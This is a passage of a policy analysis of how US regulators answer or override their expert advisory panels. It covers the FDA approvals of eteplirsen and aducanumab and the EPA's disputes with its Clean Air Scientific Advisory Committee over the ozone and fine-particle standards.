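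Unger's argument is stronger. Some boys naturally make traces of dystrophin and decline more slowly, which is a fair reason to think that small amounts might matter. But those boys had the protein from birth, and the cause of their slower decline is uncertain. The link between dystrophin and function depended on a handful of boys and on the choice of test. Woodcock accepted that it was weak for walking distance, and three of the five boys who kept their walking ability best had almost no dystrophin. The new muscle data also made her case harder to argue. They were better evidence that the drug produced some dystrophin, but they showed a smaller amount than the panel had seen when it voted no.

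At the panel meeting, Woodcock also argued more generally that regulators work hard to avoid approving drugs that fail but give little thought to the mistake of rejecting drugs that work, which harms patients. The law does not define "reasonably likely", and Unger agreed that deciding whether a drug meets that standard leaves room for judgement. Woodcock wrote in her memo that the greatest possible flexibility was justified because the disease was fatal, affected children and had no available treatment. She added that the drug had been relatively safe and that further trials would test the benefit.

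A fatal disease is a good reason to accept more uncertainty, but it does not make a doubtful effect more likely. The lack of an alternative treatment is a weaker argument for approval than it seems, because the FDA could have refused the application without ending access to the drug. Unger proposed that Sarepta supply eteplirsen to patients at cost while it compared the existing dose with a higher one. In monkeys, raising the dose from 5 to 40 milligrams per kilogram had barely changed how often cells skipped the exon, but 320 milligrams had increased it more than tenfold. Woodcock agreed that Sarepta should test higher doses, but she feared that without approval the company would run out of money to study eteplirsen and its related drugs. She told the board that it "needed to be capitalized". Her fear may have been realistic, but it has no bearing on whether dystrophin predicts a benefit.

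### What happened to the follow-up trials

Because the reasoning is public, outsiders can compare Woodcock's predictions with what happened. Her prediction about safety has held up fairly well. Reviewers worried in 2016 that only a few dozen patients had taken the drug and that the tubes used for weekly infusions could cause infections. By June 2026 more than 1,800 people had taken eteplirsen or one of its two sister drugs, and Sarepta, the company that makes them, described their safety record as favourable.

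The plan to confirm the benefit has gone badly. Woodcock's memo named two studies, one of which was the larger study that had supplied the new muscle samples. It was to compare treated boys with untreated boys who had other mutations. The 2026 review *FDA-approved antisense oligonucleotide therapies for duchenne muscular dystrophy* reports that the researchers dropped that comparison because the disease progressed differently in the two groups. They used outside records instead, which suggested that the 79 treated boys had declined more slowly. The same kind of evidence had failed to persuade the reviewers in 2016.

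The other was a planned randomised trial of a related compound. ESSENCE, which fits that description, tested the sister drugs golodirsen and casimersen against a placebo in 225 boys. Sarepta (2026) reports that after 96 weeks the treated boys climbed four steps 0.06 steps per second faster than those on placebo, which chance could easily explain (P=0.309). When the company left out 23 boys whose first measurements were taken during the pandemic, the difference rose to 0.12 (P=0.050). An analysis that drops patients after the main result is known is much weaker evidence than the planned analysis.

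ESSENCE did not test eteplirsen, and two years may be too short to detect a slow benefit. But the drugs it did test, golodirsen and casimersen, raise dystrophin by 0.92 and 0.8 percent of normal, compared with 0.28 percent for eteplirsen, according to *Microdystrophin Expression as a Surrogate Endpoint for Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy Clinical Trials*. If increases about three times as large produced no clear benefit, eteplirsen's increase is less likely to produce one.

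The FDA also required a new trial of eteplirsen itself. In 2019 Peter Stein, a senior official in the Office of New Drugs, criticised Sarepta for failing to carry it out on time, according to Pink Sheet's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs*. In June 2026, nearly ten years after the approval, eteplirsen was still on the market under accelerated approval. Unger had predicted that the drug would probably stay on sale whether or not anyone confirmed its benefit. Eteplirsen and its sister drugs brought in $228.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, so Sarepta no longer lacks the money to finish a trial, but it also has more to lose from a bad result.

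### The precedent

Califf thought the approval would not set a precedent, but Unger feared it would lead companies to seek approval with small studies showing any measurable change. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* points out that the FDA had recently refused a rival Duchenne drug tested in three randomised trials with a total of 290 patients. A company comparing the two cases might reasonably have concluded that running a larger trial was riskier.

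Unger was largely right about Duchenne drugs. The FDA has since granted accelerated approval to three more exon-skipping drugs because they raised dystrophin. He opposed golodirsen, the first of them, and the agency initially refused it, but Sarepta appealed and Stein ruled in the company's favour. All three raised dystrophin more than eteplirsen did, so the FDA has not lowered its standard further for this class of drug.

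Sarepta has asked the FDA to convert the approvals of golodirsen and casimersen to full approval, even though the drugs failed their confirmatory trial, ESSENCE. BioSpace's *Sarepta secures early 2027 FDA decision for Duchenne drugs* reports that analysts saw the agency's acceptance of the application for review as a positive sign. The FDA is due to decide by 28 February 2027. If it agrees, it will have to explain why it requires confirmatory trials when drugs can fail them and still win full approval.

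## Aducanumab, approved in 2021 against the panel's vote

On 7 June 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab (Aduhelm). Seven months earlier a panel had considered whether the company's one successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no and one was uncertain. As with eteplirsen, senior officials relied on a surrogate endpoint and overruled some of the agency's reviewers. This time they also switched to the accelerated pathway after the panel had met, so its members never voted on the question that decided the approval.

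More than six million Americans have Alzheimer's disease. In 2021 the available drugs treated only its symptoms, and the FDA had approved nothing new for it since 2003. Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid beta, a protein that forms plaques in patients' brains. Many researchers think amyloid helps cause the disease, but earlier drugs that targeted it had failed to help patients.

The House Committee on Oversight and Reform and the House Committee on Energy and Commerce investigated the approval. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022) presents their staff's findings. The committees also released FDA minutes and an internal FDA review in *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022). These documents show the agency's internal argument in detail.

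### Two identical trials with different results

In 2015 Biogen began two late-stage trials of the same design, Study 301 and Study 302. Together they enrolled 3,285 patients, according to Biogen. The patients had amyloid in their brains and either mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. They received a low dose of aducanumab, a high dose or a placebo. The main measure was an 18-point scale of memory and everyday functioning.

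In December 2018, with results from about half the patients, Biogen's trials underwent a futility analysis, which checks whether a trial is still likely to succeed. Both failed, and the company stopped them in March 2019. Doctors had kept collecting data in the meantime, and the fuller results looked different. In Study 302, patients on the high dose declined 0.39 points less over 18 months than those on placebo. The placebo group declined a little under two points, so the drug seemed to slow decline by about a fifth. In Study 301, patients on the high dose did slightly worse than those on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain (P=0.83).

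Doctors disagreed about whether a 0.39-point difference mattered. The FDA's neurologists thought that any change on this scale was meaningful to patients, and pointed to a 40 percent effect on a separate measure of daily activities. Researchers in Paris, commenting on the news site Alzforum's *FDA Advisory Committee Throws Cold Water on Aducanumab Filing*, compared aducanumab's advantage of 0.6 points over 18 months on a common memory test with the 1.37 points that older, cheap drugs had gained in six months.

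The main side effect was swelling or small bleeds in the brain. According to the drug's prescribing information, scans showed swelling in 35 percent of patients on the high dose and 3 percent of those on placebo. Swelling could also have biased the trials, because patients who had it might have guessed they were taking the drug. The neurologists replied that treated patients in Study 302 had similar results whether or not their brains swelled.

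Biogen and the neurologists attributed Study 301's failure to dosing and to a few unusual patients. Carriers of the APOE ε4 gene variant are more prone to brain swelling, so both trials at first gave them a lower maximum dose. When the swelling proved manageable, Biogen let carriers have the full dose. Study 301 was further along by then, so fewer of its patients received a full course at that dose. Its high-dose group also happened to include a few people whose disease advanced unusually fast.

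The FDA's statisticians answered each point. Patients without the gene variant had been on the full dose from the start, but they generally benefited less than carriers. In Study 302, among patients who enrolled after the change, the low dose did better than the high dose. Removing three of the four fastest decliners from Study 301 did not change its result. Biogen's explanation could still have been correct, but the company and the neurologists had looked for it after seeing the data, and a failed trial usually contains some group of patients who did well.

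### A year of joint analysis

In May 2019, two months after the trials stopped, Biogen's head of research discussed the results at a conference with Billy Dunn, who led the FDA's neurology reviewers. Dunn suggested a formal meeting. When it took place on 14 June, his team listed five possible outcomes:

- The drug did not work.
- Study 302 showed that it worked and Study 301 gave some support, which would justify full approval.
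- Study 302 showed that it worked and the FDA could explain Study 301 well enough to dismiss it, which would also justify full approval.
- The effect on amyloid justified accelerated approval.
- Biogen needed to run another trial.

The FDA and Biogen then formed a working group to analyse the data together. The House committees' staff counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between July 2019 and July 2020. By October 2019 the FDA had told Biogen that the evidence pointed to full approval. The statisticians had helped with the early analyses, but the statistical reviewer, Tristan Massie, said the neurologists then told his team they were no longer needed in the working group. A month before the FDA gave Biogen its view, Massie had told other statisticians that the evidence fell short, in a talk that the neurologists reviewing the drug did not attend.

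In reply to the committees, the FDA told Fortune (2022) that frequent contact with companies is part of its job. That is fair, and the opposite results of two identical trials were worth investigating. Public Citizen complained in December 2020 that the collaboration had compromised the reviewers' independence. An FDA internal review in May 2021 found the contacts appropriate but more extensive than usual. The larger problem was that officials who had spent a year building a case with the company were also in charge of presenting the evidence to the panel.

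### The November 2020 meeting

Normally the FDA and the company write separate briefing documents for a panel. For aducanumab they wrote one together, using a format that the agency's cancer office had introduced to avoid repetition. That office's staff recognised that the format would not be ideal when FDA reviewers disagreed. The statisticians saw the joint document two or three days before their comments were due. Massie's review was in an appendix that began on page 246. The House committees' staff also found that the FDA had asked Biogen to move an FDA-drafted paragraph into the company's section.

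The panel met online on 6 November 2020. Dunn opened with a strong case for approval. Massie disagreed. He saw "no compelling, substantial evidence of treatment effect or disease slowing" and called for another study, according to RAPS's *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*. The members praised Massie's review and criticised the briefing document as biased towards the drug. They also heard moving testimony from patients.

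The table gives the four voting questions, slightly shortened from FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020). The vote counts come from *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). Study 103 was a small early trial of different doses.

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Study 302, viewed independently and without regard for Study 301, give strong evidence that the drug is effective? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
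| Does Study 103 provide supportive evidence of the effectiveness of aducanumab? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Has the company presented strong evidence of a pharmacodynamic effect on Alzheimer's disease pathophysiology (a measurable effect on the disease process)? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| In light of the understanding provided by the exploratory analyses of both trials, along with the results of Study 103 and evidence of an effect on the disease process, is it reasonable to consider Study 302 as primary evidence of effectiveness? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

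The wording of the FDA's questions favoured the drug. Members had to judge the successful trial on its own before they voted on anything involving the failed one, and several objected. The last question referred to "the understanding" that the exploratory analyses had provided, although the panel had met partly to decide whether those analyses explained anything. The panel still did not give the FDA's neurologists the answer they wanted, because it thought the positive result was as likely to be the anomaly as the negative one.

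Dennis Selkoe, a Harvard neurologist and a leading proponent of the amyloid theory, thought the meeting had been unfair to the drug. He wrote on Alzforum that the members had not had enough time to discuss why the trials differed, and suggested that the FDA consider some form of conditional approval.

### The switch to accelerated approval

In January 2021 the FDA extended its deadline for a decision from 7 March to 7 June. On 31 March and 7 April it presented the case to an internal council of senior officials, including Ellis Unger, who had opposed the eteplirsen approval. Most members thought the evidence did not justify full approval and wanted a third trial. One argued that a mistaken approval would be worse than a mistaken refusal, because millions of people might take a drug that did nothing or harmed them.

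One senior official suggested accelerated approval, noting that it had worked well for cancer drugs and that patients were willing to accept some uncertainty. The minutes in the House committees' documents show that the council did not discuss the idea further, because nobody had presented it as an option. Three weeks later the FDA told Biogen that it was considering accelerated approval.

On the day of the approval, Dunn explained the decision to the panel's chairman in a memo, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease* (Dunn, 2021). He wrote that the conflicting trials had left the benefit uncertain, and that accelerated approval allows such uncertainty. The FDA had concluded that aducanumab clearly reduced amyloid plaque and that this was reasonably likely to help patients. He acknowledged that the panel had "not directly discussed" accelerated approval.

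Officials supported three outcomes. Patrizia Cavazzoni, who ran the drug centre, backed accelerated approval, as did Dunn and the head of the Office of New Drugs. The lead clinical reviewer and the clinical pharmacologists wanted full approval. The statisticians opposed both. The statisticians' director, Sylva Collins, put her opposition in a memo, according to *FDA Officials Ignored Scientific Concerns When Approving an Alzheimer's Drug* (2021), an account by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. Unlike Unger in 2016, none of the dissenters started a formal dispute.

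The statisticians doubted the link between amyloid reduction and clinical benefit because Study 302 found little or no correlation between how much plaque patients lost and how much their decline slowed. The pharmacologists replied that a real link across a population can be hard to see in individual patients, as happens with drugs that alter heart rhythm. That is reasonable, but if the link is visible only across groups, the results of whole trials matter more, and one of the two large trials had shown no benefit.

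According to Pink Sheet's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong*, the reviewers also cited supporting data from outside the application, on two other amyloid antibodies then in development, donanemab and BAN2401 (later called lecanemab). This was new evidence on the point that mattered, and unlike the explanations of Study 301, it did not depend on searching a failed trial for successes.

### Override or change of question

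The FDA can argue that it never contradicted its panel. The members voted on whether Biogen's trials had shown a benefit, and the agency agreed that the evidence was not strong enough for full approval. Dunn's memo suggests that the panel's doubts helped turn officials away from full approval, which they had favoured since 2019. Accelerated approval requires the drug to affect a surrogate endpoint, and no member voted against the evidence of an effect on the disease process. Accelerated approval had also been among the options since June 2019, so officials did not invent it to escape the vote.

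The case for calling the approval an override is stronger, mainly because the evidence on amyloid came largely from the trials that the panel had just considered. FDA reviewers justified the surrogate partly by the relationship between plaque and decline in Study 302, which the panel had refused to treat as reliable evidence of benefit. At the meeting, panel members accepted that the drug removed plaques but questioned whether this helped patients, and only five of 11 said that Biogen had strong evidence of an effect on the disease process.

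Using a surrogate was also a problem here because two large trials had already measured the benefit to patients directly, with conflicting results. A surrogate is useful when nobody yet knows whether patients benefit. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor on the panel, wrote that accelerated approval is "not supposed to be the backup" for trial data that are too weak for regular approval, as quoted in WHYY's *3 experts have resigned from an FDA committee over Alzheimer's drug approval*. The law does not forbid the FDA to use it that way, but an official who does so has to explain why the indirect measure should outweigh the direct one.

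The panel said Biogen had not shown that the drug worked or that removing plaque helped. The approval therefore counts as a permissive override, even though it and the votes concerned different legal questions.

### Where the panel lost influence

Changing the route was only the last of several steps that reduced the panel's influence. The FDA could have handled each of them differently without giving the panel any power to block the drug:

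- **Timing.** The FDA had leaned towards full approval for a year before it consulted the panel. It could have asked for advice in late 2019, when another trial was still an open question.
- **Internal disagreement.** The head of the Office of New Drugs learned of the dispute with the statisticians only at about the time the briefing papers were due. Had the reviewers raised it earlier, senior officials could have settled the agency's position or made the disagreement the subject of the meeting.
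- **The briefing document.** Separate documents would have put the statisticians' case next to the neurologists' instead of in an appendix.
- **The questions.** At the meeting Dunn said that the FDA was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy", as Craven reported in *FDA approves aducanumab for use in Alzheimer's disease* (2021). Since accelerated approval had been on the agency's list for 17 months, officials could have added a vote on it.
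- **The months after the vote.** The FDA had 40 days between telling Biogen about the new route and approving the drug. Its rules require only 15 days' notice of a panel meeting.

The FDA's decision not to hold a second meeting is partly defensible. It had a deadline of 7 June, many patients were waiting, and the members had discussed amyloid in November. A second meeting would probably have produced another negative vote, and officials may have thought it would add nothing. But if they expected the panel to reject the surrogate, they cannot also claim that its earlier votes were irrelevant to the approval.

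### Three resignations

Three members left the panel within days, Kesselheim and the neurologists David Knopman and Joel Perlmutter, all in protest at the approval according to HHS OIG. Kesselheim gave the fullest reasons, in a letter to Janet Woodcock, the FDA's acting commissioner. He wrote that the agency had changed its approach at the last minute and judged the drug by different criteria from those it had given the panel. He thought some of the questions had been slanted. He also cited the approval of eteplirsen as an earlier example of the same failure to use a panel's advice, and called aducanumab "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

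Another panelist complained that the FDA had given very little justification for the surrogate endpoint after disavowing it at the meeting, according to Pink Sheet's *Aduhelm Approval Firestorm Raises Question*.

Advisers do not make the final decision, and resigning is one of the few ways they can object that has consequences for the regulator. The resignations drew national attention, and the two House committees announced their investigation on 25 June, though the drug's price was also a large part of their concern. But the resignations did not change the approval, and they removed a third of the panel's non-government members, including some of those most willing to disagree. The FDA chooses the replacements. Resignation therefore works best as a single public signal, because members have to stay on the panel to influence the next decision.

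### The label and the price

The FDA approved aducanumab for "people with Alzheimer's disease", although the trials had included only people in its early stages. According to the House committees' staff, the FDA recommended this broad label. Some Biogen managers worried that the company would lose credibility by accepting it, because they had no evidence of benefit or safety in later stages. Biogen accepted the label and sought a narrower one only after public criticism and confusion among doctors. In July 2021 the FDA changed the label to recommend starting treatment in patients like those in the trials.

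None of the panel's voting questions covered which patients should receive the drug. A panel of neurologists would probably have noticed the gap between the label and the trials, which the FDA could have fixed while still approving the drug.

Biogen initially priced the drug at $56,000 a year. The company had told its board that peak sales might reach $18 billion a year and that Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, could spend $12 billion on the drug in a single year. More than 85 percent of Biogen's target patients were on Medicare.

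### Medicare as a second check

FDA approval does not oblige insurers to pay for a drug. In 2022 Medicare decided to cover aducanumab only for patients in certain clinical trials, and other insurers also refused to pay, so few patients could afford it. *Federal investigation blames FDA, Biogen for Aduhelm scandal*, in Becker's Hospital Review, links the approval and launch to those refusals and to the resignation of Biogen's chief executive.

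Medicare's decision had much the same effect as following the panel's advice, because it limited the drug mostly to people in studies of whether it worked. The panel's public vote may have contributed to that decision. Before the approval, a group of health policy researchers had urged Medicare to review the drug, partly because the FDA's own advisers had serious concerns. Other institutions can still use their own powers to act on a panel's opinion after a regulator overrules it.

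Insurers could act as a check on aducanumab because Medicare covered most of the likely patients and the price was high enough to threaten its budget. Eteplirsen, by contrast, has few patients, most of them children, and was still on sale ten years after its approval. Insurers also have a financial reason to be sceptical, so they may refuse to cover useful treatments. And they act only after the regulator has approved the product, which is too late to prevent harm from the first few uses.

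In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab, by which time alternatives were available (AJMC, 2025). A later update to Gutis (2020), *Aducanumab Setback?*, mentions the company's financial concerns. Biogen ended the confirmatory trial in May 2024 and stopped supplying existing patients in November, so the FDA never had to decide whether to withdraw the approval.

### What the investigators recommended

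The House committees' staff described the process as "rife with irregularities" and told the FDA to document all substantive contacts with companies and write rules for joint briefing documents. The agency's own review had already recommended using joint documents only when FDA reviewers agree with one another. Debate over the format has continued. According to Pink Sheet's *What Did US FDA Do Wrong In Its Review Of Aducanumab?*, the head of the FDA's cancer centre wanted to make joint documents standard for cancer panels, while Caleb Alexander, a former member of the aducanumab panel, called them risky.

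In January 2025 the inspector general reported on 24 accelerated approvals and had concerns about three, including those of aducanumab and eteplirsen. Only aducanumab's raised all three types of concern: analyses outside the original plan, unresolved objections from reviewers or advisers, and poorly documented meetings. The FDA's file recorded only five meetings with Biogen for a year in which the House committees had counted more than 40.

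The inspector general deliberately included ten drugs that people had complained about among the 24, so three in 24 is not an estimate of how often the FDA goes wrong. The review also did not judge whether any approval was correct. BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025) notes that the review uncovered no malfeasance or systemic problems.

In 2022 Congress told the FDA to set up an internal council on accelerated approval. The inspector general later asked the agency to define when a drug must go to this council, but the FDA declined. The council consists of FDA officials, so such a rule would have given more people inside the agency a say on a change of approval route without giving one to anyone outside.

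### What the later antibodies show

The best defence of the approval came from later drugs that also remove amyloid. In January 2023 the FDA granted accelerated approval to lecanemab, another amyloid antibody, which Biogen had helped develop. The FDA converted this to full approval later that year because a confirmatory trial had shown a benefit. Over 18 months, patients on lecanemab declined by 0.45 points less than those on placebo, on the scale Biogen had used for aducanumab. Donanemab received full approval in 2024.

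These results make the FDA's judgement about the surrogate look better than it did in 2021. It now seems likely that removing enough amyloid slows decline a little, though some critics had thought amyloid might play little or no part in the disease. Lecanemab's effect is also close to the 0.39 points in Study 302, which makes it more plausible that the benefit in aducanumab's successful trial was real.

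The positive results for later antibodies do not show that aducanumab works. Antibodies differ in how much amyloid they remove, how quickly they remove it, and how much swelling they cause. Most of the amyloid drugs tested before lecanemab failed, so acting on amyloid is not enough to show that a drug helps patients. Nobody has settled why Study 301 failed, and the question will probably stay open because Biogen ended the confirmatory trial early.

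The later drugs also weaken the argument that the FDA had to choose between approving aducanumab and leaving patients with nothing. Lecanemab won full approval after a completed trial with a clear result. Massie, most of the FDA's council and the panel had all given reasons to think aducanumab needed such a trial. It would have taken Biogen several more years and a great deal of money, and patients with early Alzheimer's would have lost abilities in the meantime. But few of them received aducanumab during those years anyway because of Medicare's decision.

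## Laws that make a regulator answer its experts

NRC staff answer the ACRS's letters in writing, but the 1957 Act does not make the commissioners explain a decision against the committee. The FDA rarely publishes a reply when it departs from a panel. American air-pollution law and European Union law let a regulator depart from its experts only if it gives reasons, and a court can reject reasons that are too weak.

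### The Clean Air Act

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits for common air pollutants such as ozone and soot. Under the Clean Air Act, primary standards must protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and secondary standards must protect public welfare, which includes crops, forests and visibility. The Supreme Court has read the Act to mean that a standard must be strict enough to provide this protection but no stricter than necessary. The EPA must review each standard every five years.

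In 1977 Congress created the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) to check the work of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The head of the EPA appoints its seven members, who review the evidence and recommend any changes to air quality standards. When the EPA proposes a standard, and again when it issues the final rule, it must summarise CASAC's recommendations and explain any important differences from them. Outsiders can therefore criticise the explanation before the rule is final and sue over it afterwards.

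The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, hears these lawsuits. In its 2013 ozone ruling, *State of Mississippi v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the court said Congress wanted CASAC's views in the record partly so that judges could consider them. The judges ask whether the agency looked at the relevant evidence and gave a rational explanation, but they do not decide which limit is best. This test usually favours the agency.

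### Ozone at 75 parts per billion

Ozone forms when other pollutants react in sunlight, and it irritates the lungs. In 1997 the EPA limited it to 80 parts per billion (ppb), averaged over eight hours. In October 2006 CASAC's 23-member ozone panel unanimously recommended a new limit between 60 and 70 ppb. It repeated the advice in March 2007, saying that "overwhelming scientific evidence" supported a limit no higher than 70. The EPA proposed a range of 70 to 75, and in March 2008 it chose 75.

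CASAC and the EPA agreed that ozone at 80 ppb was harmful, but they disagreed about lower levels, where the evidence was thinner. The most direct evidence came from William Adams, who had volunteers breathe ozone in a laboratory. He tested 80 and 60 ppb but nothing in between. Each of his two studies had only 30 subjects, and at most six of them lost 10 percent or more of their lung function below 80 ppb. One CASAC adviser called the number of data points "pitiful". Another thought the drops at 60 ppb might be normal variation. But CASAC pointed out that the volunteers were healthy, and that other studies had found children and people with asthma to be more sensitive.

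The EPA also had more than 250 studies comparing ozone levels with illness in the general population. Some found a link at levels well below 75 ppb. The agency replied that at low levels, ozone's effect is harder to separate from that of other pollutants.

In the final rule, the EPA said that a limit below 75 would bring significant extra benefits only if the risk continued well below the levels in the main laboratory studies and ozone caused the illnesses in the population studies at those levels. The agency was "not prepared to make these assumptions". It added that CASAC's recommendation seemed to mix science with policy, and that choosing the number was a policy judgement for the Administrator.

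Mississippi and several industry groups sued because they thought the standard too strict, while a group of states, New York City and environmental organisations sued because they thought it too lax. The court ruled in July 2013, more than five years after the EPA had set the limit. The case took so long because the EPA announced in September 2009 that it would reconsider the standard, then dropped the idea in September 2011, according to a timeline in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Ozone NAAQS Litigation Group et al. v. EPA* (2013).

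Mississippi's challenge failed partly because CASAC had unanimously found no scientific justification for keeping the old limit, and the D.C. Circuit held that the EPA could rely on such a recommendation. Following an expert panel's advice can therefore protect a regulator in court, which gives officials a reason to want the panel's support.

### Scientific and policy judgements

The states and environmental groups argued that the EPA had not properly explained why it departed from CASAC's advice. The court treated scientific and policy disagreements differently. If the EPA rejects one of the committee's scientific conclusions, it must give a sound scientific reason, and judges will examine whether the evidence supports that reason. If the EPA accepts the science but prefers a different limit for policy reasons, judges check only that the choice was not arbitrary or irrational.

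Suppose CASAC concludes that ozone at 70 ppb probably causes harm. The EPA can dispute that with evidence, or it can accept it and explain why the effects are too mild to count as adverse. It cannot simply say the science is uncertain. If the committee says that a limit of 70 ppb would give a comfortable margin of safety, it is judging how cautious the government should be, and the Clean Air Act leaves that decision to the Administrator.

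The EPA's explanation would have failed the first test because it made no specific finding about 70 ppb and referred only to growing uncertainty below 75. The judges wrote that this would have been unacceptable if CASAC had concluded that harm was likely at 70, but they could not tell whether it had. The committee never explained whether it recommended a maximum of 70 because it expected harm at that level or because it thought the range would be safe enough. It had also acknowledged uncertainty about which level would fully protect people. The court therefore treated the dispute as a disagreement between two policy judgements and deferred to the EPA's.

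Harvard law professor Lazarus (2013) writes that this distinction decided the case for the court, and that nothing in the ruling suggests the judges would have rejected a limit of 70. On this evidence, the law allowed either number, and the choice depended on who was Administrator.

The court's distinction makes sense because lung specialists are no better qualified than anyone else to judge how much risk people should bear, and at what cost. Harvey Brooks of the ACRS made much the same distinction about the Fermi reactor in 1956.

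The distinction between scientific and policy advice is hard to apply. A margin of safety depends on how many people are unusually sensitive and how much the studies might have missed, and experts know more about both than officials do. The court also held CASAC's ambiguity against it, although the committee had written its letters years before the judges explained what the letters needed to contain. An agency that dislikes a recommendation has an incentive to call it policy, because judges examine policy choices less closely.

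In the next review, CASAC was more careful to separate science from policy. In 2014 it advised that the scientific evidence supported a limit between 60 and 70 ppb, but warned that 70 might leave little margin of safety and recommended, as policy advice, a limit below 70. The EPA chose 70 in 2015, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that limit in 2019. Separating the two kinds of advice made the science harder for the EPA to ignore, but also showed the agency which advice it was free to reject.

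### The fine-particle standard

The EPA lost a similar case about fine particles, which come mainly from burning fuel and can travel deep into the lungs. In 2006 it kept its annual limit at 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air, although CASAC had recommended 13 to 14. In *American Farm Bureau Federation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009), the D.C. Circuit sent the limit back to the agency because it had not adequately explained why 15 was safe enough.

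The EPA had set the annual limit using only studies of long-term exposure. CASAC and the EPA's own staff pointed to three studies, of eight Canadian cities, Phoenix and Santa Clara County in California, that had found harm from short-term exposure where the annual average was below 15. The agency replied that it did not dispute those findings but thought it "more appropriate" to use them for the separate daily limit. The court held that this did not explain why the studies were irrelevant to the annual limit. In 1997 the EPA had used short-term studies to set the annual limit.

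CASAC had also warned that relying on the daily limit would not make some cities clean their air, because they rarely exceeded it even though their average pollution was fairly high. The agency predicted that cutting pollution on the worst days would reduce it on ordinary days too, because this had happened in Philadelphia and Los Angeles. But those improvements had probably come from controls on other pollutants, and the prediction did not cover cities that already met the daily limit.

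The judges also thought the EPA had dismissed evidence about children too quickly. A study in southern California had found that children's lungs grew less where fine-particle levels were higher, including at levels below 15. The agency set the study aside as the only one of its kind, although an earlier study of 24 cities had pointed to a similar effect.

The court sided with the EPA on another point where the agency disagreed with CASAC, because it accepted the agency's detailed explanation. Both CASAC and the EPA's staff trusted a risk assessment covering nine cities. Under one assumption, it predicted 3,700 premature deaths under the EPA's standards, and perhaps 80 percent fewer if the annual limit fell to 12. The EPA said that the underlying studies could not show whether there was a level below which particles were harmless, so the assessment would always predict fewer deaths from a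 lower limit.

The fine-particle case differed from the ozone case mainly in the kind of advice CASAC had given. On fine particles, CASAC had identified particular studies and said what they showed about the proposed limit, so the EPA had something specific to answer. On ozone, it had recommended a range without separating the evidence of harm from its preferred margin of safety. The court did not rule that 13 or 14 was the right limit for fine particles, and the EPA could have kept 15 if it had explained its decision better.

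The court considered only the reasons the EPA gave when it issued the rule, so it refused to consider a new argument in the agency's legal brief. It also disregarded a letter that CASAC sent in September 2006, shortly after the Administrator signed the rule. A panel that wants its objections to help a later legal challenge therefore has to make them before the decision, and officials have to give their reasons by then too.

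Legal Planet's *The importance of outside advisors and career staff* (2009), a blog post on the ruling, notes that courts give weight to the views of independent advisers and career staff even when political officials override them. In this case the two groups had largely agreed, which made the EPA's position harder to defend. The FDA's statisticians and its panel also agreed on aducanumab, but their agreement had no comparable legal effect.

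### What the rulings changed

The D.C. Circuit left the EPA's standards in force while the agency reconsidered them, because striking down a weak limit would have removed the protection it provided. The annual limit for fine particles therefore stayed at 15 until December 2012, nearly four years after the ruling, when the EPA lowered it to 12. The new limit was below the range CASAC had recommended in 2006. The ruling probably contributed to the change, but there was also a new administration, and the agency had more studies.

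The dispute over ozone and plants lasted longer. Ozone damages vegetation gradually, so all but one member of CASAC's panel wanted a secondary standard based on cumulative exposure over a growing season. The EPA agreed that this made biological sense but reused the eight-hour health standard. It justified the choice by comparing the health standard with a cumulative seasonal limit of 21 ppm-hours, although CASAC had advised a limit of no more than 15.

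The D.C. Circuit sent this standard back in 2013 because the EPA had never decided how much protection the public welfare required. In *Agencies May Differ from their Expert Scientific Panels*, Rutgers law professor Oren agrees with that part of the ruling, since the agency had rejected the lower values in CASAC's range without explanation. Oren concludes that an agency may differ from its scientific advisers if it gives a rational explanation. In 2015 the EPA again made the secondary standard identical to the primary one, and in 2019 the court sent it back again. The court made the agency redo its reasoning but did not require it to adopt the seasonal standard.

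### Replacing the committee

The Administrator must explain a departure from CASAC's advice but also chooses the committee's members. The Act requires the committee to include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone representing state air-pollution agencies. It does not set the members' terms or restrict the Administrator's power to remove them.

In October 2018, under President Trump, the acting Administrator, Andrew Wheeler, named five new members to the seven-seat committee. He also disbanded a panel of about 20 specialists who had been helping it review fine particles. In 2019, the new committee told the EPA that it needed more expertise and asked the agency to restore the panel or appoint a similar one. The agency gave it a pool of consultants instead.

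The disbanded specialists met on their own and recommended cutting the annual fine-particle limit from 12 to between 8 and 10. CASAC was divided over whether the limit needed to change, and in December 2020 the EPA kept it at 12. If the specialists had still been part of CASAC's review and had persuaded the committee, the EPA would have had to answer their case as CASAC's advice. Because they were outsiders, the EPA owed them only the response it owes to any significant public comment.

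In March 2021 Michael Regan, President Biden's EPA Administrator, dismissed every member of CASAC, arguing that the agency needed to restore confidence in its scientific advice. He appointed a new committee that June. Most of the new members recommended a limit between 8 and 10, and in 2024 the EPA chose 9. In January 2025, days after Trump returned to office, the EPA dismissed the whole committee again. In March it listed rebuilding CASAC among its planned changes.

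Each administration could give a reason for changing the committee's membership. Trump's officials said they wanted a wider range of views. In 2017 they barred scientists with EPA grants from the agency's committees, and Regan could cite that policy, which a federal court struck down in 2020, as a reason to start again. But a new Administrator would remove and appoint members whether the aim was to repair a biased committee or to create one. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to justify departing from the committee's advice, but it does not similarly require the agency to justify changing the members.

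The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires committees to have balanced membership, which gives courts a possible basis for intervening. But balance is much harder for a judge to assess than an explanation of particular studies, and a lawsuit over membership can take longer than the new members' review.

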